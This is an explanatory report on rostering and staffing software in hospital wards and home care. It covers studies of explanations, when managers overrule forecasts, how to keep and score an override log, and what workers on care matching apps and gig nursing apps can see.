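When a product shows a forecast and a roster on the same screen, it is easy to miss that an explanation of the forecast doesn't explain who was assigned. Rollwagen and colleagues point out, for example, that the SHAP explanations in the Taiwanese hospital's system explain the workload prediction. A nurse can test any explanation by asking whether it would change if a colleague's name were in that cell of the roster. If it wouldn't, it explains why the ward needs somebody, and the nurse still has to ask for a contrastive explanation of why they got the shift instead of a colleague.

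Some models, such as those that predict who will be available, do use information about individual staff. Feature attribution could then show why the model predicted that C was unlikely to be free on Saturday. C could correct an error in the records behind that prediction. To find out whether the error affected the roster, the ward would have to correct the prediction and rerun the optimiser.

### How planners used explanations in the Augsburg study

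An accurate explanation can still fail to help the person reading it. Rollwagen and colleagues, based mainly in Augsburg, tested their prototype with 16 staff at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers, and four were registered nurses. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud as they worked.

In the first part, participants used three versions of a forecast of care demand and staff absences. One showed a single line. Another added a shaded band for uncertainty, with a note that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The last also compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. Participants had to name the days that matched a description, such as those with the highest absences. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and naming a wrong day or missing a right one lowers them.

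| Task | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Highest absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Least uncertain care demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Most uncertain absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, out of 7 | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

Participants could find the days that needed action but had trouble reading how uncertain the forecasts were. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the uncertainty band instead of its width, even after reading the note. They found more of the days with the most uncertain absences when they used the version that showed past forecasts, but everyone used that version last, so practice could explain the improvement.

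Participants were clearly less confident with the uncertainty band than without it. The other differences in confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. Lower confidence would be a good result if the forecast really was unreliable on those days, but the study can't show this. Rollwagen and colleagues drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so their width doesn't reflect the model's actual errors. Confidence was also not reliably related to how well participants did. Several participants asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty, while one said that uncertain absences would be a reason to plan extra staff.

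In the second part, participants accepted or declined suggestions for changing the roster, six without an explanation and six with a short one, in varying order. They accepted an average of 4.44 without explanations and 4.50 with them. Their confidence was 5.69 out of 7 without explanations and 5.75 with them. Most of them liked the explanations, and several said they were more willing to follow the advice, but their decisions hardly changed. Three participants didn't notice the explanations at all.

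The explanations changed where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent, while the share spent on the roster fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that participants used the explanations as reassurance instead of checking the roster. This concern is reasonable, since a planner would look at the roster to find out whether a suggestion leaves two novices working together. But extra text takes time to read, and spending a smaller share of time on the roster doesn't prove that anyone checked it less well.

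The number of accepted suggestions also can't show whether the explanations were useful. Rollwagen and colleagues do not report including any deliberately wrong advice. If all six suggestions were good, accepting more would be an improvement, but if two were bad, a useful explanation should have led people to reject them. A follow-up study could include known errors and count how many of them participants catch with and without explanations. A ward could do the same in a training session, using an old roster.

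The study had only 16 participants, all from one hospital, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The roster and forecasts used partly invented data that didn't always match the participants' own wards. The explanations were only short labels such as "reduction of overstaffing", so the study didn't test how planners would use a contrastive explanation that named the alternatives and their penalties.

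### Explanations and the feeling of fair treatment

Workers judge how a decision was made as well as what it was. Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that either a person or an automated system had refused their holiday request. Participants received no explanation, an explanation based on equality (the same treatment for everyone), or one based on equity (usually treatment in proportion to each person's contribution).

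Participants felt a human decision-maker treated them with more respect and gave them more say, but saw the automated system as more consistent. Leaving out the explanation made people feel less informed only when the decision-maker was human. Perhaps they didn't expect a computer to explain itself. Whatever the cause, a manager shouldn't take a lack of complaints about an unexplained roster as evidence that staff have the information they need.

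The study measured reactions to an imagined refusal of a holiday, which is different from being assigned a night shift. It also measured whether people felt fairly treated, and an explanation can influence that feeling even if the decision is unfair. Worker A could find "everyone follows the same rules" an acceptable explanation and still have worked the third night in all three example weeks.

In a second part, participants acted as the decision-maker and could hand the decision to an automated system. Those who delegated an unpleasant decision often held someone or something else responsible for it. Once a head nurse knows that C could work Saturday night at no extra penalty, leaving the shift with A is the head nurse's decision, though the head nurse may be similarly tempted to tell A that the computer chose it.

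## Deciding when to overrule the system

Swapping A and C is easy to justify once the head nurse knows that C could work Saturday night at the same penalty. Most overrides, meaning changes a person makes to what the system proposed, are harder to justify. They usually make the roster or the staffing figure look worse by the system's own measure, so the person making the change is betting that the measure has missed something.

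### When a change is likely to help

Suppose the system recommends 12 nurses for Tuesday's day shift and the head nurse wants 13. The extra nurse is likely to help if the head nurse knows something that isn't in the system's data, if that fact affects Tuesday's workload, and if adding the nurse breaks no other rule. All three conditions could hold if, for example, intensive care has phoned the head nurse about a patient who will transfer at noon.

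Before overruling the system, the head nurse should find out whether it already has the information behind the change. In the emergency department Hu and colleagues studied, the day-ahead forecast already used the weather forecast, so a manager who added a nurse because of expected snow could have been counting the snow twice. The head nurse can check this quickly in a list of the forecast's inputs, which the vendor should be able to supply.

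A fact the system doesn't have may also have little to do with the decision. If a surgeon goes on leave on Monday, there will be fewer new patients later in the week, but patients who had surgery on Friday may still need care on Tuesday. A complaint that last Tuesday was exhausting may mean that the forecast was too low, or that two nurses called in sick. In the second case, the ward needs better cover for absence rather than a higher forecast.

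Even a justified change can cause problems elsewhere. Moving a nurse from Monday night to Tuesday's day shift breaks the rest rule. Borrowing a nurse from another ward may leave that ward short, and a checker that covers only the first ward won't detect the shortage. Late changes also affect the people who have to work them. Kwon (2024) argues in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* that inconsistent schedules may help shops match staff to demand but may also harm employees' well-being and performance.

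If staff make the same override every week for the same reason, that reason should be built into the system. A forecast trained on enough records should pick up a regular Thursday rush on its own, and someone can add a missing rule to the optimiser. A person's knowledge is most useful when the records contain little relevant information, for example in the first weeks after a ward takes on a new kind of patient.

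### Evidence from shops and warehouses

The main field experiments on overrides come from outside care. In one, at a US car parts retailer, a tool flagged poorly selling products for removal from the shelves, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the buyers were right by comparing stores that followed their overrides with a random selection of stores that ignored them. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

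The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77 per cent less profitable. The overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market, but most of the parts were older, so the overall result was negative. Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that a new part has no sales history, but buyers can ask its manufacturer how it is selling. Car dealers do most of the repairs during the warranty period and buy directly from manufacturers, who therefore learn about demand before the retailer does. The researchers heard in interviews that buyers and suppliers have such conversations all the time.

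The difference between new and familiar situations also applies to care. A head nurse whose ward is about to receive its first stroke patients can ring a ward that already treats them. The percentages don't apply, because the trial measured profit. A missing nurse can leave a patient without care, which is more serious than an unsold part taking up shelf space, so a hospital can't infer from a 5.77 per cent loss of profit that its head nurses should stop changing the figures.

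*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, similarly reports that managers' overrides improved forecasts when there was little historical data or a lot of uncertainty, but could do harm when managers were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. On a ward, a manager who is responsible for the staffing budget has a reason to lower the staffing figure, while a nurse who will work the shift has a reason to raise it. Choi, Forker and colleagues, in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, suggest controls that align people's incentives with the organisation's. On a ward, somebody who neither holds the budget nor works the shift could review a sample of the overrides.

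People also depart from instructions for reasons other than disagreement. In Alibaba's warehouses, software prescribes which items go into which box and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that packing workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that doing so increased packing time. They distinguish "information deviations", where the worker knows more than the algorithm and has a better solution, from "complexity deviations", where the worker can't or would rather not follow the instruction exactly.

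Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm cut the rate of switching from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent and the average packing time by 4.5 per cent.

The distinction is very useful in care. When the emergency department's nursing leaders couldn't find enough nurses to follow a recommendation, they may still have agreed with it. Alibaba's solution is more dangerous in this setting. A larger box uses a little more cardboard, but if a staffing system learned that managers can rarely fill 12 places and began to recommend 11, managers would deviate from it less often and patients would be left short of care.

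Shop managers who can change a labour forecast and the resulting schedule have the job closest to a head nurse's. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022) studied such managers in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, and Kwon presents their overrides as a way to increase a store's labour productivity. This is a reason not to assume that the loss in the car-parts trial applies to staffing. The evidence is still provisional, since *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* lists the study as a working paper in 2026. Productivity is also a poor goal for a ward, where it would rise if fewer nurses looked after the same number of patients.

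### Changing the estimate and leaving the calculation to the software

The buyers in the 2020 trial replaced the tool's final decision. In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change the forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that these changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with automation alone. The two trials involved different decisions, so where people intervened can't fully explain why one showed a loss and the other a gain. Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily bring more profit. Similarly, correctly predicting a busy night may not help a ward that can't find anyone to work it.

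There is good reason to expect better results when people supply the estimate. According to a grant summary from the US National Science Foundation, people in laboratory studies often know something useful about upcoming demand but lose the advantage by calculating poorly. *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms* tests a method called FIND that separates the two tasks. A person gives a single estimate of demand, and the software uses earlier estimates to work out how likely other levels of demand are, then calculates how much to order. In eight experiments covering a broad range of conditions, FIND did better than every other ordering method tested. It worked equally well in the four experiments where participants got their hints as images, colours or tones. That is encouraging for head nurses, who often find it hard to put into numbers their sense that a ward is about to get busier,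 although the experiments were not workplace trials.

The same idea could work for staffing. Suppose a head nurse estimated that each of 20 earlier shifts would need 12 nurses. The need turned out to be 11 on four shifts, 12 on eight, 13 on six and 14 on two. The ward has decided that one missing nurse is as bad as three spare ones. For each staffing level, the software can now add up the missing and spare nurses there would have been over the 20 shifts, counting each missing nurse as three spare ones.

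| Nurses on each shift | Missing nurses | Spare nurses | Cost (3 × missing + spare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 26 | 0 | 78 |
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 34 |
| 13 | 2 | 16 | 22 |
| 14 | 0 | 34 | 34 |

When the head nurse next estimates 12, the software should therefore recommend 13. The estimate is reasonable, but it doesn't account for how much worse it is to be short-staffed than overstaffed. If the head nurse learns of a transfer and raises the estimate to 13, the software repeats the calculation with the shifts on which the estimate was 13.

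Staff may also be more willing to use a system that takes their knowledge into account. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) reports a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which products to stock. On average, workers were reluctant to follow the advice, but they became more willing once the algorithm included their own sales forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), similarly argues that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Greater willingness doesn't make the advice better, and a head nurse may accept a poor staffing figure because it includes their own estimate.

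The vending-machine workers also avoided using the algorithm on the busiest machines. A ward that lets head nurses choose when to use a new system should check whether they use it only on quiet shifts, since its results there may not hold on busy ones.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. On a ward, a manager might publish the system's figure of 12 nurses even though intensive care has rung about a transfer. Managers may accept the figure because it looks precise, changing it takes work, and they often have to justify changing it but not accepting it. Rollwagen and colleagues suspected something similar when planners seemed to use explanations for reassurance, but they didn't report testing whether planners would catch bad advice.

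The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice after seeing the system make a mistake. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Managers made larger corrections after poor forecasts from AI than after equally poor ones from a traditional model. The researchers attribute this to people expecting more of AI and so being more disappointed. Managers made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved, so they weren't simply hostile to AI.

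One bad miss is weak evidence against a forecasting system. If a system's forecasts are off by two or more nurses on one shift in ten, the chance of at least one such miss in the first ten shifts is 65 per cent. A head nurse who gives up on the system after its first bad miss will therefore probably give up within ten shifts. That would be the wrong decision if the head nurse's own estimates are off by as much on two shifts in ten, but nobody will know unless someone records those estimates too.

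McKinley and colleagues advise planners to step in when they know about a special event that the system hasn't accounted for, such as a supplier's strike. A manager with such information should act on it even if the system has a good record, but one who only remembers a recent bad day should probably leave the system's figure alone.

### Keeping an override log

A ward can find out whether its overrides help by keeping a log. Each entry needs the system's figure, the changed figure, the time of the change and the name of the person who made it. Before the shift starts, that person also needs to write down the fact behind the change and where it came from, because it is easy to come up with a reason once everyone knows how busy the shift was. A separate box should show whether they disagreed with the figure or couldn't fill the places. Only disagreements count as overrides when the ward scores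 the log.

After the shift, someone adds the actual need. At 384 minutes per nurse, 4,940 minutes of care would take 12.9 nurses.

| Shift | System | Changed to | Reason written beforehand | Actual need | Closer figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday day | 12 | 13 | Transfer from intensive care at noon | 12.9 | Manager's |
| Wednesday night | 6 | 7 | None | 6.1 | System's |
| Friday day | 12 | 11 | Surgeons cancelled four operations this morning | 10.8 | Manager's |
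| Saturday day | 10 | 12 | "Saturdays are always hard" | 10.6 | System's |

The forecast already uses the day of the week, so the reason for Saturday's change added no new information. The result also depends on the scoring rule. The system's figure was 0.6 of a nurse too low and the manager's was 1.4 too high, so the system's was closer. But if being short counts three times as much as having staff to spare, the system's error scores 1.8 and the manager's 1.4, which makes the manager's figure better. The ward should therefore choose its scoring rule before it compares any figures.

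The measure of actual need can also be biased towards the override, because a ward with an extra nurse may record more care, which makes the extra nurse look necessary. Rating how ill and dependent patients were is less prone to this bias than counting completed tasks. Ideally, the rater doesn't know the system's staffing figure or the one that replaced it.

### Scoring 40 overrides

Suppose the ward has logged 40 overrides of the staffing figure after three months. The ward counts an override as better if it was closer to the actual need than the system's figure.

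| Overrides | Better | Not better | Total | Share better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a recorded reason | 15 | 3 | 18 | 83% |
| Without one | 7 | 15 | 22 | 32% |
| All | 22 | 18 | 40 | 55% |

The split by reason is much more informative than the bottom row, which on its own makes overriding look little better than tossing a coin. The split between new and old products was similarly useful for the car-parts retailer. If having a reason made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 500. The exact rates are far less certain because there were so few overrides. The long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 96 per cent for overrides with a reason and from 14 to 55 per cent for those without.

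The gap doesn't prove that writing a reason improves a decision. Managers who knew about a transfer had something to write, while those acting on a vague worry may have left the box empty. If the hospital makes the box compulsory, managers will soon write things like "busy ward", and the 83 per cent will probably fall. It makes more sense to let them leave it empty and to ask them about the result later. The seven unexplained overrides that turned out well deserve particular attention, because the managers may have noticed something nobody has thought to enter yet.

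A count of better and worse overrides doesn't show how large each change was. If the 22 good ones each brought the staffing figure half a nurse closer to the number needed and the other 18 each moved it a whole nurse further away, the ward gained 11 nurse-shifts of accuracy and lost 18. The log should therefore also add up the sizes of the errors.

The ward can't detect automation bias from an override log, because the log contains only the changes people made. The manager kept the system's figure on about 230 other shifts in those three months and may have had good reason to change some of those figures. To find out, the ward can score the independent estimates that the nurse in charge writes as part of the forecast check. If the nurse's estimates are often more accurate than the system's figures but the manager keeps publishing the system's, the ward is overriding too little.

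People who override the system should see how their overrides turned out. IESE Business School describes a study of seven sales campaigns at the fashion retailer Zara, in which managers received feedback on the revenue they had achieved. Feedback that was easier to interpret had a strong effect, and the managers who had overridden the tool most became more likely to follow it. A ward would want its feedback to show when overrides helped as well as when they didn't, so that a head nurse whose reasons are usually sound feels free to keep acting on them.

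### Why the choice of person is different

This kind of scoring works for staffing numbers because both figures can be checked against the same shift. If patients needed 12.9 nurses on Tuesday, 12 was too few and 13 was about right, whichever number the ward used. The measurement problems make the comparison less exact, but it is still possible.

A choice between two people can't be checked against a shared result, because only one of them works the shift. Suppose the system puts A on Saturday night and the head nurse changes it to C. If the night goes badly, nobody knows whether it would have gone better with A, since the patients might have been just as ill or A might have called in sick. The same doubt applies if the night goes well. Counting every uneventful night in the log as a successful override would make almost any head nurse look excellent, because most nights are uneventful whoever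 is in charge.

In the car-parts trial, researchers solved this problem by ignoring a random selection of overrides, so they could compare what happened when overrides were followed and when they weren't. A hospital can't reasonably do the same with a head nurse's warning that someone is too unwell to take charge. It could choose at random when two nurses are equally suitable and compare sickness or swaps over many shifts. But a single ward would wait years for enough such cases, and the result would apply only to choices that made little difference.

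The log can still record whether the stated fact was true, whether the new roster kept every rule, and how much the total penalty changed. If the head nurse wrote that A's childcare had fallen through, someone can confirm that with A. Even this check is harder in home care, where a coordinator may know something about a client and an aide that isn't in any record. Over several months, the log will also show who gains from the changes and who gets the extra nights.

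### Override rates as a target

A low override rate could mean that the system is good, that staff have stopped checking it, or that they are afraid to disagree. A high rate could mean that the forecasts are poor, that the staff records are out of date, or that head nurses dislike the product. These causes need different remedies, but managers may be tempted to set a target for the rate because it is easy to count.

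A target for reducing overrides can also lead managers to drop the wrong ones. Suppose the hospital tells the ward in the example to cut its 40 overrides by about half. The head nurse could roughly meet the target by dropping either the 22 overrides without a written reason or the 18 with one. Dropping the 22 leaves 18 overrides, of which 15 are improvements. Dropping the 18 leaves 22, of which only seven are improvements. The head nurse might still drop the 18, because overrides with a written reason take more effort and are easier for a superior to question.

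Managers can be under pressure to accept the system's advice even without a formal target. BloombergQuint reported that in the spring of 2019 Amazon's executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on staffing recommendations that the software refreshed every 15 minutes. The managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but were mostly supposed to leave it alone. The head of the shipping department at the time believed that the team would do better than the software, and recalled that the early message was to let it fail so that its developers could learn. Letting the software fail is less risky in a warehouse, which can recover from a badly staffed quarter of an hour by sending some parcels late, than on a ward. A ward can still learn from its system's mistakes if the head nurse corrects them and the log keeps the original figure.

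## Checking home care visits and app-based shifts

A head nurse who puts the wrong person on a shift usually hears about it by the next handover. In home care, the worker visits alone, and only the client sees the work. The client may be too ill or forgetful to call the office about a problem. Care coordinators therefore have less information than ward managers when they decide whether to overrule the software, and when they check later whether that decision was right. Apps that fill single shifts in hospitals and nursing homes create a similar problem, because the company that sent the nurse isn't in the building and the manager on site may never have met her.

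Home care agencies mostly record attendance. An app can log that a worker arrived at 9.02 and left at 9.31, but the log would look the same if the worker couldn't use the hoist. So an agency has to do more of its checking before the visit, and ask more questions afterwards, than a ward does.

### Workers who don't know that software is choosing

Home care workers can't check a matching system if they don't know it exists. Solano-Kamaiko, Tan and Ming, with colleagues at Cornell University (2025), interviewed 22 home care workers, agency staff and worker advocates. They found that the workers didn't know AI already played a part in their jobs, mainly through the shift-matching systems agencies had adopted. The workers also didn't understand how a system could use their data or why it might keep that data.

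Agency staff knew more about the systems but hadn't necessarily tested them. In *AI is reshaping home care, but most workers don’t know it* (2025), a news report on the research, Solano-Kamaiko says most of the staff assumed the systems were trustworthy because they worked efficiently. An agency can't tell from seeing a shift filled in five minutes whether the aide suited the client.

The study interviewed only 22 people across three groups, so it can't show what share of home care workers are unaware. That share also depends on what counts as AI. The news report describes systems that match on availability, qualifications and patients' needs, which a few written rules could do. An aide may know that "the computer" sends out shifts without calling it AI. To check the system, she needs to know what information it uses more than whether it is called AI. If she knows that it works from a list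 of her skills, she can ask to see the list and correct it.

Participants also feared that agencies would blame workers for the software's mistakes and leave them to prove it was wrong. This fear is realistic when nobody else is in the house. An aide who finds that a client needs more than she can do has to refuse at the door or carry on, and either choice can look like her own failure. Agencies can help by saving each offer exactly as it was sent, along with the care plan the aide could see at the time. Solano-Kamaiko argues that workers need to understand how AI applies to their own situation more than how it works. An agency could probably explain this on one page, listing the data its matching uses, who can correct the data, and whom to call about a bad match.

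### Rosters that changed during the day

Similar problems existed before the current products. In 2022, Salter, Vonk and Fromm interviewed 16 workers in New Zealand for *Experiences of Digital Technology for Home Support Workers*. The workers' employers had moved rosters, client notes and leave requests onto phone apps. Office schedulers seem to have made most of the decisions, rather than a learned model. The apps let schedulers change a roster in real time, and workers had to keep up. One worker could see her visits ten days ahead, while another could see only that day's and the next day's. Late changes left some clients confused about when their carer was coming, and one worker said changes reached her phone while she was driving.

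The records used for the rosters also had gaps. Some employers didn't enter extra visits in the app, so workers kept their own lists. One worker had asked for a holiday about six weeks earlier and was still waiting for a reply, and another couldn't request study leave because the app had no option for it. A matching program that uses these records would treat both workers as available.

Some employers had also replaced local managers with call centres, which helps show what a coordinator contributes. One worker's former manager had known all the clients in the area, but the call centre staff didn't know them and had no care training. In one case a call centre added a client to a worker's day without knowing enough about either of them, and the worker found on arrival that the job was beyond her skill. Workers in one district shared some of the lost knowledge in a group chat, where they told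 each other what they needed to know before covering for a colleague. Software can't use this information unless somebody copies it into the client's record, and some of it is too private to copy.

Salter and colleagues recruited most participants through a union's closed Facebook group, and one of the three researchers works for that union. They describe the participants as older, experienced and inclined towards activism. The participants' accounts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Two participants, however, welcomed the loss of local managers because it gave them more freedom.

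### What a coordinator should check

A coordinator can make six checks before confirming an assignment. Software can help with each one, but it is limited to the information in its records.

| Check | What software can compare | What the coordinator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Skills for this client | Qualifications on file with the tasks in the care plan | Whether the plan is current, and whether the worker has done the task before |
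| Continuity | How often this worker has visited this client | Whether the client wants the worker back |
| Real travel time | Planned journeys with logged ones | Parking, stairs, and whether the worker has a car this week |
| Safety | Recorded hazards and earlier reports | Who will answer if the worker rings for help |
| Language | The languages listed for each of them | Whether they can talk about pain and medicines in it |
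| Acceptance | Whether the worker replied yes | Whether the offer described the job properly |

The skills check depends on the care plan, so a program can correctly match a worker's certificates to the listed tasks and still send the wrong person if the list is out of date. One of the New Zealand workers had visited a client that morning whose plan was two years old. Another was sent to cover a client who had no plan because the coordinator had told the family to write one.

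Several of the workers also believed that schedulers offered fewer hours to people with higher qualifications because their hourly pay was higher, and one had decided not to train further for that reason. They had no figures to prove it. But if a matching system ranks workers by cost, the coordinator should find out whether it first finds everyone who can do the job well, or whether a small saving can outweigh experience with the client's condition.

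Schedules tend to put other aims ahead of continuity. ShiftCare's *Non-Medical Home Care Staffing Shortages and AI-Powered Scheduling*, a software vendor's article, describes a schedule that minimises travel, keeps workers as busy as possible and sends the same caregiver to the same client "when possible". These aims often conflict, so continuity here is a soft constraint, and its penalty weight determines how often the client sees an unfamiliar caregiver. A coordinator can measure continuity as the share of a client's visits made by the main aide. For a client with 20 visits in a month, that share is 75 per cent if one aide makes 15 of them, but 10 per cent if ten aides make two each, even if every visit took place and every aide was qualified. During the pandemic, one New Zealand worker was seeing 10 to 15 clients a week, most of them new to her.

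The coordinator can check safety by ringing the out-of-hours number to see who answers. One worker found a client bleeding after a fall and had to wait in a call centre's queue for advice. In the past, she would have phoned her manager. Another said her local office no longer had a nurse to ask. The coordinator should also look for earlier reports about the household, such as harassment of a previous aide, which may be in an email and not in the matching system.

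HHAeXchange's *Why We Built CareMatch*, another vendor's article, lists language among about a dozen things a coordinator has to consider for each match. A tick beside "Spanish" doesn't show whether an aide can understand a frightened client, but a phone call between the two before the first visit usually will.

A worker has to explicitly agree to a visit or shift before it counts as accepted. A worker in the New Zealand study said she had to contact a person to confirm nearly everything she did in the app, because sending a message didn't prove that anyone had received it. A read receipt doesn't show that the worker agreed, and a worker who agreed to "personal care, 30 minutes" hasn't agreed to lift someone alone.

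### Thirty minutes late by the sixth visit

Travel time deserves a separate calculation because small errors add up over a day. Suppose a worker has six half-hour visits with five journeys between them. The software allows 10 minutes for each journey, but each takes 16, including parking and finding the right door.

| Visit | Planned arrival | Actual arrival | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0 |
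| 2 | 8.40 | 8.46 | 6 |
| 3 | 9.20 | 9.32 | 12 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 10.18 | 18 |
| 5 | 10.40 | 11.04 | 24 |
| 6 | 11.20 | 11.50 | 30 |

The worker reaches the last client just as that visit should be ending. An optimiser and a validator would both accept this plan if they used the 10-minute figure.

The worker can hide the problem by leaving early. If she cuts each of the first five visits from 30 minutes to 24, a punctuality report will show no late arrivals, but five clients will lose a fifth of their care. If she stays the full half-hour each time, she finishes 30 minutes late, or two and a half hours over five such days. An agency that pays only for planned travel wouldn't pay her for that time. Some of the New Zealand workers already received little for travel. One was paid $6 for a 28-kilometre return trip that took half an hour.

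An agency whose workers log in and out at each visit already has the data to correct its planned travel times. It can compare the time between leaving one client and reaching the next with the time planned for that journey. The comparison should use the same time of day, since a road that is clear at 11 may be busy at 8. The agency should also check for missing entries. In New Zealand, location tracking often failed in rural areas with poor phone coverage, so the longest journeys may be missing from the average.

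Lateness warnings are another source of information. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that rates working conditions on digital platforms, reports in its US ratings that apps for elder care workers track a worker's location and notify her if she is too far from the next client to arrive on time. The worker in the example could get a warning on all five journeys. One worker with many warnings may be slow, but if everybody who makes the same journey gets a warning, the planned time is wrong.

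With 16-minute journeys, the six visits and the travel between them take 260 minutes, but the plan allows only 230. The coordinator can extend the worker's paid hours or give one visit to another worker. The remaining five visits and four journeys would take 214 minutes, leaving 16 minutes spare in case a client needs more time after a bad night.

### What a care app shows the worker

Home care workers employed by an agency can at least phone a coordinator. Fairwork describes apps that now do much of the coordinator's job. For healthcare workers, a scheduling program approves someone for a shift, notifies the worker and the facility, records the hours and sends the pay. For elderly care workers, the app also processes documents and reschedules shifts.

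For *Uber for Nursing*, a Roosevelt Institute brief, Wells and Ustek Spilda (2024) interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants who took shifts through apps in the United States. The brief covers companies such as CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey and ShiftMed. It concludes that the apps encourage nurses to work for less, give them little certainty about their schedules or the work, and place them in unfamiliar settings without introducing them to the facility. The Roosevelt Institute's *Gig Nursing Is the Latest Threat to Labor* (2024) adds that workers bid for shifts by offering to work for the lowest wage and that the apps rate them through an opaque process.

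A nurse who bids for a shift and loses can't tell whether someone undercut her, her rating was too low, or the shift was already filled. Her price is the one thing she can change straight away, so she will probably lower it next time, even if price had nothing to do with the result.

What people can see also depends on the type of platform. For *Regimes of socio-technical control in Spanish care platform work*, Rodríguez-Modroño and Medina-Calvo (2026) examined 34 platforms for care and domestic work and interviewed 22 workers. They distinguish three types of platform: marketplaces, where clients and workers find each other; on-demand platforms, which assign short jobs; and digital agencies, which place workers with a family for longer.

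| Platform | What the worker sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Job posts, her own price and public reviews | How the platform orders the profiles |
| On-demand | An offer, a suggested rate and a rating | Who else got the offer, and how rates and commissions are set |
| Digital agency | The family and the contract | The other candidates, and the references the agency passes on |

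Workers on a marketplace can see that competition is fierce. One said that a post drew 20 or more messages or calls within an hour. On-demand platforms show workers less. One platform ranked its workers from bronze to diamond and took €5 or €6 in commission from bronze workers on each job. Digital agencies offered more security through formal contracts but kept control of selection. One worker said she resigned from a live-in job because the agency had concealed what the work involved.

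A rating can also measure something other than the quality of care. A client sexually harassed one marketplace worker, who then got negative reviews in retaliation. A manager who sees only her average score would rank her below a colleague who had never met that client. Before a low rating counts against a worker, a person should read the reviews behind it and check whether the worker complained about something at around the same time.

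Another worker raised her price on an on-demand platform and stopped receiving offers. The software may have cut her offers because of the new price, clients may have chosen cheaper workers, or demand may have fallen that month. She can work out whether the gap is unusual. If she normally gets two offers a week and they arrive at random, the chance of a week without any is about 14 per cent, so one such week is very weak evidence of a change. The chance of three in a row is about one in 400. By then something has almost certainly changed, but she can't identify the cause from her own phone. Comparing notes with colleagues who kept their old price would help. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Health Care Work* (2025) looks at how home care workers might use such data together.

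The platform could answer her question if it recorded, for each shift, who qualified, where the software ranked each person, what rate it offered them, and why it left anyone out. This record could show a worker that she ranked fourth of nine because of price, without naming her colleagues. Platform workers' legal rights to such information vary by country.

The manager of a nursing home usually sees only a name and a licence. AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing Part II* (2026) describes such platforms as hiring without interviews, detailed background checks, orientation or training. A nursing assistant in Georgia, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Uber For Nursing Part II Appendix C Primer on Gig Nursing* (2026), said that on her app shifts in nearby nursing homes she had no one to talk to when she needed help. The facility can fix this itself. Before the shift starts, the manager can confirm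 that the nurse has used the ward's equipment, show her where the emergency trolley is, and name the colleague who will answer her questions. A nurse who arrives ten minutes before a night shift with 30 residents has no time for this, so the facility should include a paid half-hour for it in the shift offer.

These American reports overlap heavily, so they don't independently confirm each other. Wells and Ustek Spilda also worked on the Fairwork ratings, and AI Now draws on both studies. Like the Spanish interviews, the reports show how workers experience the apps, but not how often an app sends someone to an unsuitable shift.

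### Filling a cancelled shift at 2 am

Some vendors now say their software can fill home care shifts while agency staff are asleep. ShiftCare says on its website that when a shift is cancelled, its software "doesn't wait for humans" but finds, invites and allocates the best available worker, day or night. Caribou describes a system that detects an open shift, picks suitable caregivers, contacts them by phone, text and email, assigns one, updates the agency's records, and checks in with the caregiver after the visit. HHAeXchange says its AI can confirm a shift and that the coordinator steps in when the situation isn't straightforward.

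The vendor Caribou advertises filling shifts ten times faster, with 18 per cent less spending on overtime, but neither figure measures whether clients got someone suitable. There is little independent evidence on AI in home care generally. A scoping review, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing*, found mostly studies of development, validation or early use.

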